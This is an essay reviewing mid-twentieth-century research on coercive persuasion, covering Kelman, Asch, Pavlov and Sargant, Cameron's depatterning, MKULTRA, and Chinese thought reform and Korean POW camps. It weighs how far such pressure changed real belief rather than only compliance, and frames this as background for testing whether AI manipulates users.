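# How far coercive pressure changes beliefs, and what that means for testing whether AI manipulates users

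## What it means for pressure to change a belief

Coercive pressure is the use of threats, confinement, isolation or exhaustion to get a person to say, do or believe something. Nobody disputes that it can change what people say and do, but researchers have argued since the early 1950s about whether it can also change what they believe. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) traces the word "brainwashing" to Edward Hunter's 1951 book *Brainwashing in Red China*, which adapted a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind. Within a few years people were using the word for secret-police interrogation, prison-camp lectures and ordinary Communist schooling, and writers were explaining it by conditioning, stress, guilt or group pressure. Researchers now want to test whether AI systems can manipulate their users, and this older work is an obvious place to look for evidence of how heavy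 pressure affects belief.

Part of the trouble is that one word covers very different results. A newspaper could call a prisoner brainwashed because he read out a statement under guard, or because he still defended that statement at home two years later. It helps to keep four outcomes apart:

- What the person says, which includes confessions, public statements and answers on any form that someone in authority will read.
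- What the person does, such as signing a document, informing on a cellmate or handing over money.
- What the person privately believes, when they gain nothing by professing it.
- What the person still believes weeks or months after the influence has ended.

Compliance is saying or doing what someone demands without believing it. An internalised belief is one the person holds privately. Durable belief change is change that a researcher can still measure weeks or months after the influence has stopped. Suggestibility is the tendency to accept a suggested claim or to change an answer under pressure. It can lead to either compliance or a change in belief, since someone who changes an answer when a questioner presses them may have come to believe the new answer, or may only want the questioning to stop.

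### Kelman's three processes

The social psychologist Herbert Kelman began by distinguishing public conformity from private acceptance, but found this two-way split too coarse. In *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), he replaced it with three processes, and he set out the full model in *Processes of Opinion Change* (1961). He was prompted partly by accounts of thought reform, the Chinese Communist programme of confession, criticism and study meant to remake beliefs. The people in those accounts seemed to believe what they were saying, but their new beliefs were isolated from the rest of their values and depended heavily on outside support, so they fitted neither of his original categories.

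In what Kelman calls compliance, a person goes along with an influencer to get a reward, avoid punishment or win approval. The influencer has power because they control things the person needs. The person should express opinions adopted this way only when the influencer can observe them.

In identification, a person adopts a belief because it belongs to a relationship that helps define who they are, such as membership of a party. They believe it in private as well as in public, but they express it only when acting within that relationship, and it depends on continuing social support. Kelman classed the "brainwashed" prisoner's change of belief as identification. The prisoner is helpless and disoriented, and his captor has the control and direction he lacks. His identity is under severe threat, and he tries to recover it by adopting the captor's views, including the captor's view of him.

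A person internalises a belief when its content fits their own values. The influence depends on the source's credibility, and the belief gradually becomes independent of that source. Internalised beliefs, in Kelman's sense, can be unreasonable. For example, someone may internalise a racist attitude because it fits their paranoid picture of the world.

The model implies a practical test. Compliance should vanish when nobody is watching the person, identification should fade when the relationship ends, and an internalised opinion should survive both changes. A sincere private answer given inside the prison cannot separate identification from internalisation, because both produce such answers. (Kelman's "internalisation" is narrower than the everyday sense of "internalised belief", which covers any privately held belief, including one that comes from identification.) Kelman also warned that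 real cases usually mix the three processes.

There is some evidence that the middle category is real. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia article on thought reform and related practices, describes a common pattern in which people's attitudes shifted inside a tightly controlled setting and shifted again after they left. Many did not simply drop the ideology on release, as people who had only pretended would, and seemed torn about what they had come to feel. This suggests that they had not just been pretending, though someone who had might also feel torn because they had collaborated.

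### Coercion, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change a belief or an action, whether by fair or unfair means. Coercion penalizes refusal or makes it impossible. *Extreme Influence* describes psychological coercion as procedures that pressure people to comply in order to escape a punishing experience. Its examples include public humiliation and sleep deprivation. It contrasts these procedures with attempts that rely on content, such as new information or an appeal to authorities.

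A threat gives someone a reason to act, but seldom a reason to believe anything. If a man with a gun orders you to say that the earth is flat, you have an excellent reason to say it but no reason to believe it. So coercion has to change beliefs indirectly. It might impair the person's judgement, or it might force them to act like a believer until they conclude from their own behaviour that they believe, which is the route *Extreme Influence* favours. It might also simply keep them in the room while someone argues with them.

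That last route is the core of Edgar Schein's definition of coercive persuasion. Schein, a psychologist who interviewed released prisoners for the US Army, used the term for "unusually intense and prolonged persuasion in a situation from which they could not escape". The captivity makes it coercive, but it is still persuasion and involves a real clash of views. Schein and colleagues preferred this term to "brainwashing", which suggested an esoteric technique for emptying and refilling a mind and did not match what the prisoners had gone through.

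Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning. It doesn't require threats, as when a salesman invents a deadline so that the customer has no time to think. Coercion can leave reasoning intact, as when a prisoner weighs a beating against a signature and signs. The two overlap in cases like sleep deprivation, which punishes and may also dull judgement. Because manipulation is defined by how the influence works, a manipulative attempt can fail completely and an honest argument can change a belief greatly, so manipulative tactics and changes in belief have to be measured separately.

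### One false confession, measured four ways

Suppose a prisoner signs a false confession to being a spy. He may have signed because he feared what would happen if he refused. He may have traded his signature for an early release. He may have come to doubt himself and wonder whether something he once did amounted to spying. Or he may have adopted his captors' view and now see himself as a guilty man who deserved his arrest. Here is roughly what each explanation predicts.

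| Why he signed | What he says under guard | What he does when no guard can see | What he tells someone he trusts | What he says a year after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | "I am guilty" | Drops the act | "I did nothing" | "I did nothing" |
| Bargaining | "I am guilty" | Only what the deal requires | "I did nothing" | "I did nothing" |
| Doubt | "I am guilty" | Hesitates, goes over his memories | "I may have done it" | Depends on what he has learned since |
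| Conversion | "I am guilty" | Acts on the belief unasked | "I did it" | "I did it", unless the belief needed the prison to support it |

Accusers and newspapers tend to rely on the prisoner's signature, but it rules out none of the four explanations. His behaviour is better evidence, at least in principle. If he urges a cellmate to confess when nobody in authority could learn of it, fear and bargaining seem unlikely to be the reason. But in the Chinese prisons, cellmates were themselves the main source of influence, so a prisoner was rarely unwatched by people who mattered.

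A private answer narrows down the possible explanations the most. "I did nothing" rules out conversion and doubt, leaving fear and bargaining. Both are forms of compliance, so asking about belief can't distinguish them; that requires knowing what the captors threatened and promised. "I did it" rules out fear and bargaining as the full explanation, provided he trusts the person asking.

The later answer is stronger evidence of what he believed if he still calls himself a spy than if he denies it. When he says so at home, where he loses friends and perhaps a job for it, neither the guards nor the bargain can easily explain his answer. Some American civilians did affirm false confessions of espionage to reporters in Hong Kong after their release from China. A denial at home fits a man who never believed the confession equally as well as one who believed it sincerely for two years and then stopped.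 A returning prisoner also has a strong reason to tell his own government that he never meant what he confessed.

### Asch's lines

Researchers cannot make clean measurements of this kind in prisons, but the psychologist Solomon Asch made some in a classroom, using far milder pressure. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), he sat one male student among a group of others, usually seven to nine, who were secretly working with him. Everyone looked at a line on one card and called out which of three lines on a second card had the same length. The student answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer, choosing a line that was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Nobody argued with the student or threatened him, and Asch had told the others not to look directly at him or feign surprise at his answers.

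Across those 12 rounds, the 123 students in the main experiment gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time. Another 37 students, who judged the same lines in writing without knowing anyone else's answers, were wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. Of the 123, 29 never went along with the group and 6 went along every time.

Nearly two-thirds of the answers went against a unanimous group, so the common reading of these figures, as proof of how easily a group sways an individual, is lopsided. Griggs reviewed 20 introductory psychology textbooks and found that only one gave the larger figure, according to the British Psychological Society.

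The experiment that bears most directly on private belief is a small variation in which Asch had 14 students arrive "late". This gave the experimenter an excuse to have them write their answers down instead of calling them out. They still sat in the same seat and heard the same wrong answers.

| Condition | Students | Hears the wrong answers | Answers aloud | Errors on the 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
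| Main experiment | 123 | Yes | Yes | 36.8% |
| Written answers | 14 | Yes | No | 12.5% |
| Control | 37 | No | No | 0.7% |

About two-thirds of the agreement disappeared when the group could no longer hear the student's answer. If the table is taken at face value, having to answer in front of the group accounts for about 24 percentage points of the effect, and hearing the group be wrong accounts for about 12. The first part looks like compliance. The second may include students who had begun to distrust their own eyes, although their answers were not wholly private because the experimenter would still see them. The split is also rough. Asch cautioned that 14 students were too few to establish a conclusive statistical difference, and the latecomers stood a little outside the group from the start.

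Asch interviewed each student straight after the session. Among other things, he asked whether the group's answers had come to look right to the student, and whether the student had ever given an answer he knew to be wrong. Many students replied guardedly, particularly those who had often gone along with the group, and Asch judged that the replies as a whole understated the group's effect. Asking people in private is better than asking them in public, but they can still be too embarrassed to answer candidly.

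A person who makes the same false statement ten times may be standing by the first one without becoming more convinced. Of the 94 students in Asch's experiment who went along with the group at least once, over half had done so by the second round on which the group was wrong. Those who gave way early tended to keep giving way, and few who held out at the start weakened later. Asch attributed some of this steadiness to students feeling committed to being consistent, and he left open whether the effect of longer or weaker pressure would build up over time. The experiment provides no evidence on the fourth outcome, because Asch explained the trick to all the students before they left.

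### Why a change needs a comparison group

Asch's 37 controls show that the lines were easy to judge. Without them, the 36.8 per cent error rate might have reflected hard lines rather than pressure from the group. The main experiment also supports this, since its students made 3 errors in 738 judgements on the rounds where the group answered correctly.

The same reasoning applies to a prison or a religious commune, where the comparison is much harder to get. People often change their minds about politics and religion because of events, new friends, age or boredom. In an invented example, 20 of 100 prisoners leave an indoctrination programme with a better opinion of the government that held them. If 15 of 100 similar prisoners come to the same view in a jail with no programme, the programme accounts for about 5 percentage points. Someone who measured only the first group, before and after,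 would see a change of 20 points and could wrongly attribute all of it to the programme.

The right comparison group also depends on the question. Comparing prisoners who went through a programme with prisoners in a jail without one shows what the programme added to captivity. Finding out what captivity added requires a comparison with people who heard the same lectures but were free to leave. Without that second group, a study of coercion may attribute a change in belief to fear when the arguments in the lectures caused it.

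How people were chosen for the sample also matters. Schein and colleagues sought out and interviewed fifteen people who had gone through the full force of thought reform in prison and had either changed or successfully resisted. A sample chosen this way can show that a reaction occurs and suggest how it comes about, but not how often it occurs. Schein and colleagues asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses.

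## Exhaustion and breakdown: the theory of Pavlov and Sargant

Kelman explained the "brainwashed" prisoner by his relationship with his captor. A rival explanation from the same decade held that enough fear and fatigue will make anyone's nervous system shut down, which clears away the person's old beliefs and lets whoever is in charge at that moment replace them. According to *On 'modified human agents'*, a history of Cold War neuroscience, Edward Hunter had already claimed that Russian and Chinese psychologists were manipulating minds with a mix of Pavlovian theory and modern technology. The British psychiatrist William Sargant turned the idea into a medical theory in *Battle for the Mind* (1957).

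### Overstraining a dog

The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov trained dogs to expect food after a signal, such as a metronome beating at a certain rate or a weak electric current through the leg. After enough repetitions, a dog salivated at the signal alone. Pavlov could measure the strength of this learned response, called a conditioned reflex, in drops of saliva. The dogs also learned which signals did not mean food, so a dog that salivated at a tone of 500 vibrations a minute would not salivate at one of 490.

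Pavlov then looked for ways to break the training down. Sargant describes four:

- Strengthening the signal, for example by raising the current until the dog could no longer cope with it.
- Lengthening the wait between the signal and the food, so that a dog used to waiting five seconds had to hold out for much longer.
- Mixing up signals for food and for no food, so that the dog could not tell what was coming.
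- Weakening the dog's body through overwork, fever, intestinal illness or castration, and then applying one of the other strains.

How much strain a dog could stand depended on its temperament. Some dogs broke down under light strain, while the calmest might do so only after castration or illness. Pavlov came to believe that every dog had a breaking point.

Pavlov used the term "transmarginal inhibition" for the way the nervous system damps itself down when strain exceeds what it can handle. He thought this protected the brain from damage. He described three phases. In the equivalent phase, strong and weak signals produce the same amount of saliva. In the paradoxical phase, weak signals produce more saliva than strong ones, because a strong signal now only deepens the shutdown. In the ultraparadoxical phase, the training reverses, so the dog responds only to the signals it had learned to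 ignore. It may also become attached to an attendant it used to dislike and attack a master it used to love. The drop counts in this table are invented, but they follow Pavlov's pattern.

| State of the dog | Strong signal for food | Weak signal for food | Signal for no food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 drops | 5 drops | 0 drops |
| Equivalent phase | 5 drops | 5 drops | 0 drops |
| Paradoxical phase | 2 drops | 5 drops | 0 drops |
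| Ultraparadoxical phase | 0 drops | 0 drops | 5 drops |

An accident in 1924 suggested that a dog's breakdown could go further and erase its recent training. Flood water came in under the door of Pavlov's laboratory in Leningrad and rose until the caged dogs were swimming with their heads against the tops of their cages. At the last moment an attendant pulled them down through the water and out of the cage doors. Some of the dogs went from frantic excitement into collapse, and when Pavlov's laboratory retested them, their recently trained reflexes had gone. Other dogs had only become more excited, and they kept their training. Pavlov later let a trickle of water run in under the door, and the sight of it upset the dogs again.

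The flood removed only recent training, and only from some of the dogs. This is the closest Pavlov's work comes to a wiped mind. Most of the affected dogs could regain the training, although that might take months of patient work. In Sargant's account, the laboratory spent those months restoring the old reflexes, not installing different ones.

Sargant also relied on the dogs with stable temperaments that broke down only after castration or illness. Their new behaviour often outlasted their physical recovery, and Pavlov found it very hard to remove. He saw the same persistence in people of strong character who change their convictions after an illness or a famine. But the dogs' new behaviour was a symptom of breakdown that nobody had chosen for them, such as pawing repeatedly at the experimental stand.

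### Soldiers, converts and prisoners

In 1944 Sargant was treating soldiers who had broken down in battle when an American colleague, Howard Fabing, urged him to read Pavlov's late lectures. Sargant gave each soldier a drug and got him to relive the episode that had caused the breakdown. He might tell a tank crewman, for example, that he was trapped in a burning tank and had to fight his way out. According to *Over the Edge*, a 2013 lecture by the writer Mike Jay, Sargant favoured ether, which he gave through a mask while the man was strapped down.

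When the fear or anger reached its peak, the soldier would often fall back motionless on the couch, come round soon afterwards and report that many of his symptoms had gone. Recalling the episode without much emotion did little good. Invented scenes, such as being in a burning tank, often worked better than real ones.

At around the same time Sargant picked up the journal that John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, kept in 1739 and 1740. Wesley told his hearers that they had to choose at once between damnation and his own faith. Many became wildly excited and some collapsed. Sargant thought that the fear of hell was doing the same work as the burning tank. He then extended the comparison to people on trial in Communist countries who declared, sincerely as he believed, that their whole past had been criminal. His theory of how this happens to a person runs roughly as follows:

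1. Someone works on the person's fear, anger or excitement until it reaches an abnormal pitch.
2. If the pressure continues, the person's nervous system gives way, as the dogs' did. They may become highly suggestible, reverse their likes and dislikes, or collapse.
3. Their old beliefs lose their hold, and they accept suggestions that they would normally reject out of hand.
4. They recover, and may keep the new belief for the rest of their life.

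Sargant called much of this "a useful working hypothesis" and said more research was needed. He also left out conversions brought about purely by intellectual argument. He is bolder in his introduction, where he promises to show how beliefs can be "forcibly implanted in the human brain". Bertrand Russell read an advance copy and told Sargant he was inclined to accept the theory, though he did not know enough medicine to judge it.

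### Where the comparison with dogs fails

The soldiers are Sargant's best evidence. He treated them himself, and he and his colleagues published the wartime cases in medical journals. According to *Over the Edge*, he claimed to have treated 10,000 casualties by the end of the war, in papers full of dramatic case histories, though studies supporting his treatments were rarer. But the treatment relieved the soldiers' symptoms, and a man who stops shaking after an imaginary tank fire has not adopted a new politics or religion. Sargant also chose his patients carefully and offers no comparison with soldiers who had the same drugs and attention without the terror, so it is hard to say how much the collapse contributed even to the relief of symptoms. Time's *Psychology of Brainwashing*, reviewing the book the year it came out, called the theory "pat" and the step from broken-down soldiers to virtually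 any mind "a flying leap".

A conditioned reflex is also a poor stand-in for a belief. The reflex links a signal to a bodily response, while the belief that you once spied for the Americans is a claim about your past. That belief is tied to memories of where you went and whom you met, and you can check it, doubt it or argue about it. We learn very little about whether exhaustion can remove such a belief by removing a dog's habit of salivating at a metronome. Dogs also cannot pretend. Sargant saw this as an advantage, since a dog will not explain its behaviour away afterwards. But it means that experiments on dogs can't help with the main question about a prisoner, which is whether he believes his confession or is only saying it.

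The closest parallel is probably the dog that turns on its master. Time gives the example of a man who, after an interrogator has hounded him day and night, suddenly begins to see the interrogator as a friend and protector. Something like this may well happen, but it is a change of attachment rather than belief, since a man can be grateful to his interrogator and still know that he was never a spy.

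Sargant's selection of cases is also a problem, because he looked for sudden conversions in the historical record and noticed that many followed intense emotion. To show that the emotion caused the conversions, he would also have needed to look at people who trembled at Wesley's sermons and went home unchanged, and people who converted quietly after reading a book. A theory with three phases, four temperaments and a final collapse can also be made to fit almost any outcome. A person who goes numb is in the equivalent phase, one who changes sides is in the ultraparadoxical phase, and one who does neither has not yet had the right stress. Pavlov reasoned in much the same way about dogs that resisted total breakdown, and remained convinced that the appropriate stress, properly applied, would affect them all.

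Sargant applied the theory in this way to Patty Hearst, an heiress who was filmed robbing a bank with the radical group that had kidnapped her two months before. In 1975 her lawyers asked him for an expert statement. After five long interviews he concluded that her conversion was involuntary and "ultraparadoxical", and that her first weeks of confinement would have been enough to convert her to anything. By then the robbery was more than a year old, and nothing he could observe would have distinguished a reversal in her nervous system from loyalty to her captors or a free choice. Her lawyers never called him to testify, and the jury sided with the prosecution, which argued that she had acted willingly.

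The theory is weakest at explaining why people adopt one belief rather than another. Collapse might explain why someone gives up an old belief, but not why one person then speaks in tongues while another confesses to being a Trotskyite. In *That Old Time Religion, or, Pavlov Methodized, or, Shake, Rattle and Roll*, a broadly friendly review of Sargant's book, Shalizi points out that the outcome depends very strongly on what people believed beforehand and how they were trained. Most people who speak in tongues have heard others do it. Wesley's hearers presumably believed in God and hell before he arrived, so he had to change their beliefs much less than the theory implies. Saying that beliefs reverse doesn't explain which new belief people adopt, because most beliefs have several opposites. For example, a disillusioned capitalist might become a communist, a fascist or a monk.

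Shalizi also argues that a change lasts only where the person's surroundings support it. Wesley's converts had a church to join, while the American prisoners who professed Communism in Korea mostly dropped it fairly soon after they got home. If collapse had fixed the new belief in the brain, going home should have made much less difference. The pattern fits Kelman's identification better, though it would also appear if the prisoners had only been pretending.

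Sargant also suggested that Russian and Chinese interrogators had learned from Pavlov, but he offered little direct evidence. The physicians Lawrence Hinkle and Harold Wolff, who studied Communist interrogation for the US government in the 1950s, traced the methods to ordinary police practice.

Parts of the theory still hold up. People do have breaking points, and Sargant watched many soldiers reach theirs. Strong emotion seems to have helped some patients when a calm retelling did not, and an invented scene could trigger that emotion as well as a real one. Frightened, exhausted people are plausibly easier to pressure, although controlled experiments on sleep loss are better evidence for this than Pavlov's experiments on dogs. The claim that an old belief can be erased and replaced with a new one is much stronger, and neither the dog experiments nor the soldiers' cases support it.

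### Cameron's attempt to erase and rewrite

One psychiatrist, Ewen Cameron, tried to do this to people directly. He ran the Allan Memorial Institute, McGill University's psychiatric centre in Montreal, from 1943 to 1964. He mainly wanted to cure schizophrenia, and hoped to do so by breaking up patients' disturbed patterns of thought and behaviour and then building healthier ones in their place. Thomas Ban, who worked there, recalls in *The Ewen Cameron Story* that for Cameron it was never clear where treatment ended and research began.

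Cameron called the erasing stage "depatterning". *The work of Donald Ewen Cameron* (Torbay, 2023) traces the method through his published papers. Sedatives kept the patient asleep for 20 to 22 hours a day over ten days, and then a long series of electroshocks began. At first the patient lost some memory but still recognised the hospital, the doctors and his family. Next he lost his sense of place and time, but he noticed the loss and asked where he was. In the end he stopped asking, and his delusions had disappeared along with most of his other thinking. Robert Cleghorn, the colleague who succeeded Cameron, writes in *The McGill Experience of Robert A. Cleghorn, MD* (1990) that it took 30 to 60 shocks to reach this stage and that staff then kept the patient there for about a week. At this stage patients might not know whether they were married, and some were incontinent.

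In the rewriting stage, called "psychic driving", Cameron played patients a recorded sentence again and again, in their own voice or someone else's. He did this to some sedated patients for up to 20 hours a day over 10 to 15 days. He also used LSD, and sometimes kept patients in partial sensory isolation so that they had little to attend to except the recording. The lawyer George Cooper examined the affair for Canada's justice minister. In *Opinion of George Cooper, Q.C., Regarding Canadian Government Funding* (1986), he concluded that the institute had used massive electroshock, drug-induced sleep, psychic driving and the other procedures that nine former patients described in a lawsuit against the US government.

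The treatment destroyed memories. Linda Macdonald entered the institute in March 1963 as a 25-year-old wife and mother. At 49 she wrote that she had no memory of existing before October 1963 (Macdonald, 2020, *Breakthrough*). Charles Tanny went in with a painful nerve condition of the face. According to Torbay's summary of his daughter's 2019 class action, he had more than 50 days of sleep treatment with frequent electroshock, lost nearly all his memory and came home distant and volatile. These accounts come from a patient and from a family seeking compensation, but they agree with Cameron's own procedure, which included warning relatives to expect a blank in the patient's memory.

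Cameron claimed that his treatment made patients forget more of their schizophrenic behaviour than of their normal life. But he encouraged families to help patients rebuild their memories of normal events, and presumably nobody helped them remember their delusions. That alone could have produced the difference.

Cameron had even less evidence that the rewriting worked. In one study he reported that patients consistently accepted the recorded messages aloud and acted on them. This could easily have been compliance, since a drugged inpatient has good reason to agree with a doctor who controls both the tape and the date of discharge. At least one patient had the opposite response. After at least 25 hours of psychic driving, part of it under LSD, on themes that included giving up drink, she could not remember some of the themes and had an urge to drink. Cameron described this as an "inversion"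 of the message.

Cameron reported better results in his longer follow-ups. Of 18 patients with neuroses who heard recordings for at least two years, he judged 44 per cent recovered and 39 per cent improved. But Cleghorn points out that psychiatrists then had no exacting criteria for judging such changes, and he calls Cameron's charts of them impressionistic. Cameron also reported a pattern seen in Sargant's converts: new traits did well when the patient's relatives accepted them, and the old symptoms came back when relatives opposed the change or failed to support it.

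Cameron could support depatterning with a comparison in which 10 per cent of his depatterned patients with schizophrenia returned to hospital, against 31 per cent of untreated ones. But the depatterned patients also took chlorpromazine, a new antipsychotic drug that worked well by itself, and had two years of close aftercare, so the difference can't be attributed to depatterning. After Cameron left in 1964, Cleghorn appointed a group to make the more useful comparison, with patients treated with drugs alone. Its leader, A. E. Schwartzman, reported in October 1965 that depatterning had no advantage over chlorpromazine or similar drugs by themselves. In response, Cleghorn limited electroshock to ten treatments per course unless he approved more, though he was not a neutral judge, having doubted the method for years.

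### MKULTRA and its missing records

The CIA funded some of Cameron's work through MKULTRA, an umbrella programme for secret research on drugs and behaviour that ran from 1953 to 1964. Hektoen International quotes the programme's stated goal, which was to develop materials that could be used in clandestine operations "to control human behavior". Starting in January 1957, the agency gave Cameron $69,000 over the next few years through a front organisation, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology. Torbay compares his papers from before and after the grant and finds the same research question and much the same procedures. She thinks he probably never knew where the money came from. The grant is evidence that the CIA hoped his methods would work, but it has no bearing on whether they did.

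The CIA's director, Richard Helms, and MKULTRA's chief, Sidney Gottlieb, destroyed most of the programme's original records in 1973, according to the National Security Archive. The CIA (1977) later reported that it had found seven boxes of related documents, and its director at the time testified about them at a hearing published as the US Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977). The boxes covered 149 subprojects but generally held no status reports. The Canadian record also has gaps. Cooper found that government departments had destroyed many of their routine files. He saw no medical records, and he interviewed no former patients because his terms of reference limited him largely to people with government connections.

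Some subproject may therefore have produced a result nobody has ever seen. This is less likely for Cameron's work, because he was ambitious, published throughout and presented his findings as favourably as he could. He claimed that many patients recovered or improved, that fewer returned to hospital, and that patients accepted the recorded messages and acted on them. Patients could have done this without privately believing the messages.

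## Captivity, isolation and forced confession

Cameron tried to remake people with sedatives, electroshock and tape recordings, whereas the Chinese Communists mostly used other prisoners. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* describes Russian and Chinese techniques as police methods developed by trial and error, without drugs, hypnosis or help from scientists. These methods produced much cooperation, and in a few cases they seem to have changed Westerners' beliefs for years.

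The Chinese arrested several hundred European and American missionaries, businessmen and professionals on the mainland and subjected them to thought reform in prison. Several thousand United Nations soldiers underwent a milder version in North Korean prisoner-of-war camps. In his 1960 survey, *Brainwashing*, Schein doubts that the Chinese arrested anyone in order to convert them, since prisons there tried to reform every inmate. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), likewise treats the Korean effort as an export version of a programme aimed mainly at the Chinese themselves.

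### The group cell

The police did not usually tell a foreigner the charges against him. They made it clear that they considered him guilty and that his first task was to work out what his crime had been. Officials judged guilt "objectively", so anything that could have harmed the Chinese people was a crime, even if he had meant no harm.

In the most thorough prisons, especially the one in Peking, the prisoner then joined a cell of Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. They believed he was guilty and saw it as their duty to "help" him, because the cell could not advance while one member held out. They shouted at him, hit him and spat on him, and they kept up the pressure day and night for weeks or months. If the guards had manacled his hands behind his back, he needed his cellmates to feed him. The food was poor, interrogations interrupted his sleep, and he received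 no letters and only Communist newspapers. Prisoners slept so close together that they had to turn over in unison, and if he took up too much room, his cellmates called it bourgeois selfishness.

Schein explains the effect of all this in three stages:

- Unfreezing: the pressure wears down the prisoner's body, his ties to other people and his picture of himself, until he is looking for a way out.
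- Changing: he starts to see that his cellmates mean what they say, comes to identify with one or more of them, and re-examines his own past by their standards.
- Refreezing: his new attitudes settle into place, if they fit his other values and the people around him support them.

The changing stage explains how someone could sincerely confess to a crime he had not committed. The prisoner was expected to go back over things he had really done, without inventing any, and judge them from "the people's standpoint". By that standard, his letter about a trip through farmland had perhaps given the Americans economic information, and his chats with embassy staff about student morale could have helped their psychological warfare. A prisoner could therefore call himself a spy without any false memories, because his idea of what counts as spying had changed. This was a real change of belief, though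 much less mysterious than newspaper readers imagined.

Schein and colleagues thought guilt contributed a lot to unfreezing. One of their subjects confessed to working for an organisation he had invented, because he expected his captors to let him go in return. They didn't, and he began to ask himself why he had given in. He confessed and retracted three or four times, thinking less of himself each time. Schein and colleagues suggest that for someone in this position, believing the confession may be easier than admitting that he lied out of weakness.

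A prisoner could also believe his confession and still change it out of self-interest. Another subject had gradually accepted his cellmates' definition of crime and come to think he was guilty of espionage. Then he read that supposedly brainwashed soldiers had gone to a mental hospital after returning to America. He was afraid of ending up there too, so he rewrote his confession to make it look harmless to Americans. Anyone comparing the two versions might have concluded that he had never believed the first.

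Schein probably overstates the power of group pressure from cellmates. He writes that the unanimous view of several other people is virtually impossible to resist, and he cites Asch's experiments as the best evidence. But the students in those experiments resisted the group more often than not. Cellmates who keep up the pressure for months are presumably much harder to resist, but Asch did not test anything like that.

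Lifton studied thought reform through individual life histories. He interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, and later made follow-up visits. He describes thought reform as having two basic elements, confession and re-education. He sorts the Westerners into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. The qualifier "apparent" is sensible because many people's views changed again after release.

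Lifton also studied Chinese intellectuals who went through the same programme outside prison, at universities and "revolutionary colleges". In *Deception, Dependency, and Dread*, Langone takes the university cases as proof that thought reform did not need physical debilitation. This counts against any theory, such as Sargant's, that treats physical collapse as essential.

### The camps in Korea

Chinese forces might greet a captured soldier with a handshake and the words "Congratulations, you have been liberated." They told him that capitalists had tricked him into fighting. They said they would treat him as a brother if he was willing to study and cooperate, but that if he refused, he deserved harsh treatment and might never go home.

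Most of the men were captured in the winter of 1950–51, when food, shelter and medicine were so short that more than 40 per cent of the prisoners died within six months. Conditions improved a lot in the spring, after the Chinese moved the survivors to permanent camps along the Yalu River. There the Chinese tried to break up the prisoners as a group. They separated the officers and later the sergeants from the other men, and put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of the squads. They banned religious services and removed any new leader who emerged. They ran informers and let the prisoners know it, so that no prisoner could be sure he could trust his friends. An interrogator might show a man military information in a fellow prisoner's handwriting, without mentioning that the other prisoner had copied it from a manual the Chinese already owned.

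Much of the pressure came through small rewards and concessions. A cooperative prisoner got cigarettes, fresh fruit or more freedom of movement, and the most pro-Communist essay won a prize of food. A man who wanted his letter home to arrive put some peace propaganda in it. Soon after reaching a permanent camp, most men had to sign a long list of rules. Months later the commandant might accuse one of them of spitting in a forbidden place, and offer to drop the punishment if he criticised himself in front of his company. Prisoners usually slipped in enough slang to mock the procedure, but the others still saw them humiliate themselves.

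The Chinese also gave daily lectures, followed by compulsory group discussion. The lectures were often crude, and one lecturer told his American audience that very few of them owned cars. Criticism sessions like those in the Peking cells turned into mockery, presumably because the other members of the group were Americans who didn't believe what they were taught. Only a few prisoners in the camps were "progressives", while a doubter in a Peking cell was surrounded by believers.

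The US Army had a psychiatrist interview every returning prisoner before he reached the United States. Schein, who took part in this programme in 1953, concluded there had been almost no ideological conversion. Most men had withdrawn into themselves, cooperating enough to survive while trying not to help Chinese propaganda. He also thought isolation had damaged their judgement, because a man who trusts nobody has no one to ask whether signing a petition is harmless or disloyal. On this account, isolation can lead someone to collaborate without changing his politics.

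### Confessing to germ warfare

The Chinese put captured airmen under more concentrated pressure. In February 1952 they began accusing the United States of germ warfare, and they wanted confessions to prove it. Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 other airmen confessed publicly, according to *On 'modified human agents'*.

*Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) drew on the Air Force's long interviews with its returned airmen. The Chinese released 235 of them after the armistice, and about half had some direct experience of attempts to extort a false confession. At least one other airman died during such an attempt. Biderman, a social scientist working for the Air Force, grouped the captors' methods under eight headings.

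| Method | Examples | Effect, in Biderman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Solitary confinement | Removes social support and makes the prisoner depend on his interrogator |
| Monopolising attention | Darkness or bright light, a bare cell | Fixes his mind on his immediate situation |
| Exhaustion | Semi-starvation, lost sleep, long interrogations | Weakens his ability to resist |
| Threats | Death, never going home, harm to his family | Creates anxiety and despair |
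| Occasional indulgences | Favours, promises | Gives him a reason to comply and stops him adjusting to hardship |
| Shows of power and knowledge | Taking his cooperation for granted | Makes resistance look futile |
| Degradation | Filth, insults, no privacy | Makes resisting cost more self-respect than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Forced writing, petty rules | Builds a habit of complying |

He deliberately left torture off the list. Many airmen suffered violence, but interrogators seldom used it systematically to get a confession, and when they did, the attempt was especially likely to fail completely. Fear of violence worked better, and so did making a man stand or sit at attention, in one case day and night for a week with only brief rests. Because the prisoner's own body causes the pain, he fights himself instead of the interrogator. He also tends to overestimate what his captors would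 do if he sat down.

Biderman distinguishes making a prisoner compliant from teaching him what to comply with. The second was often harder for the interrogators. Besides a signature, the Chinese wanted the airman to describe his crimes in detail, place them in a wider conspiracy, repent, and thank his captors for enlightening him. But they rarely explained this, and some of what looked like resistance was simply a failure to understand what they wanted. The prisoner had to guess, building a story out of irrelevant events in his own life that also matched what other prisoners were inventing. One man's case dragged on for two years.

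North Korean interrogators, who had not yet learned the elaborate Chinese procedure, got false confessions more quickly. The Chinese procedure was a rather inefficient way to get signed statements, which counts against the idea that it was a refined method of control.

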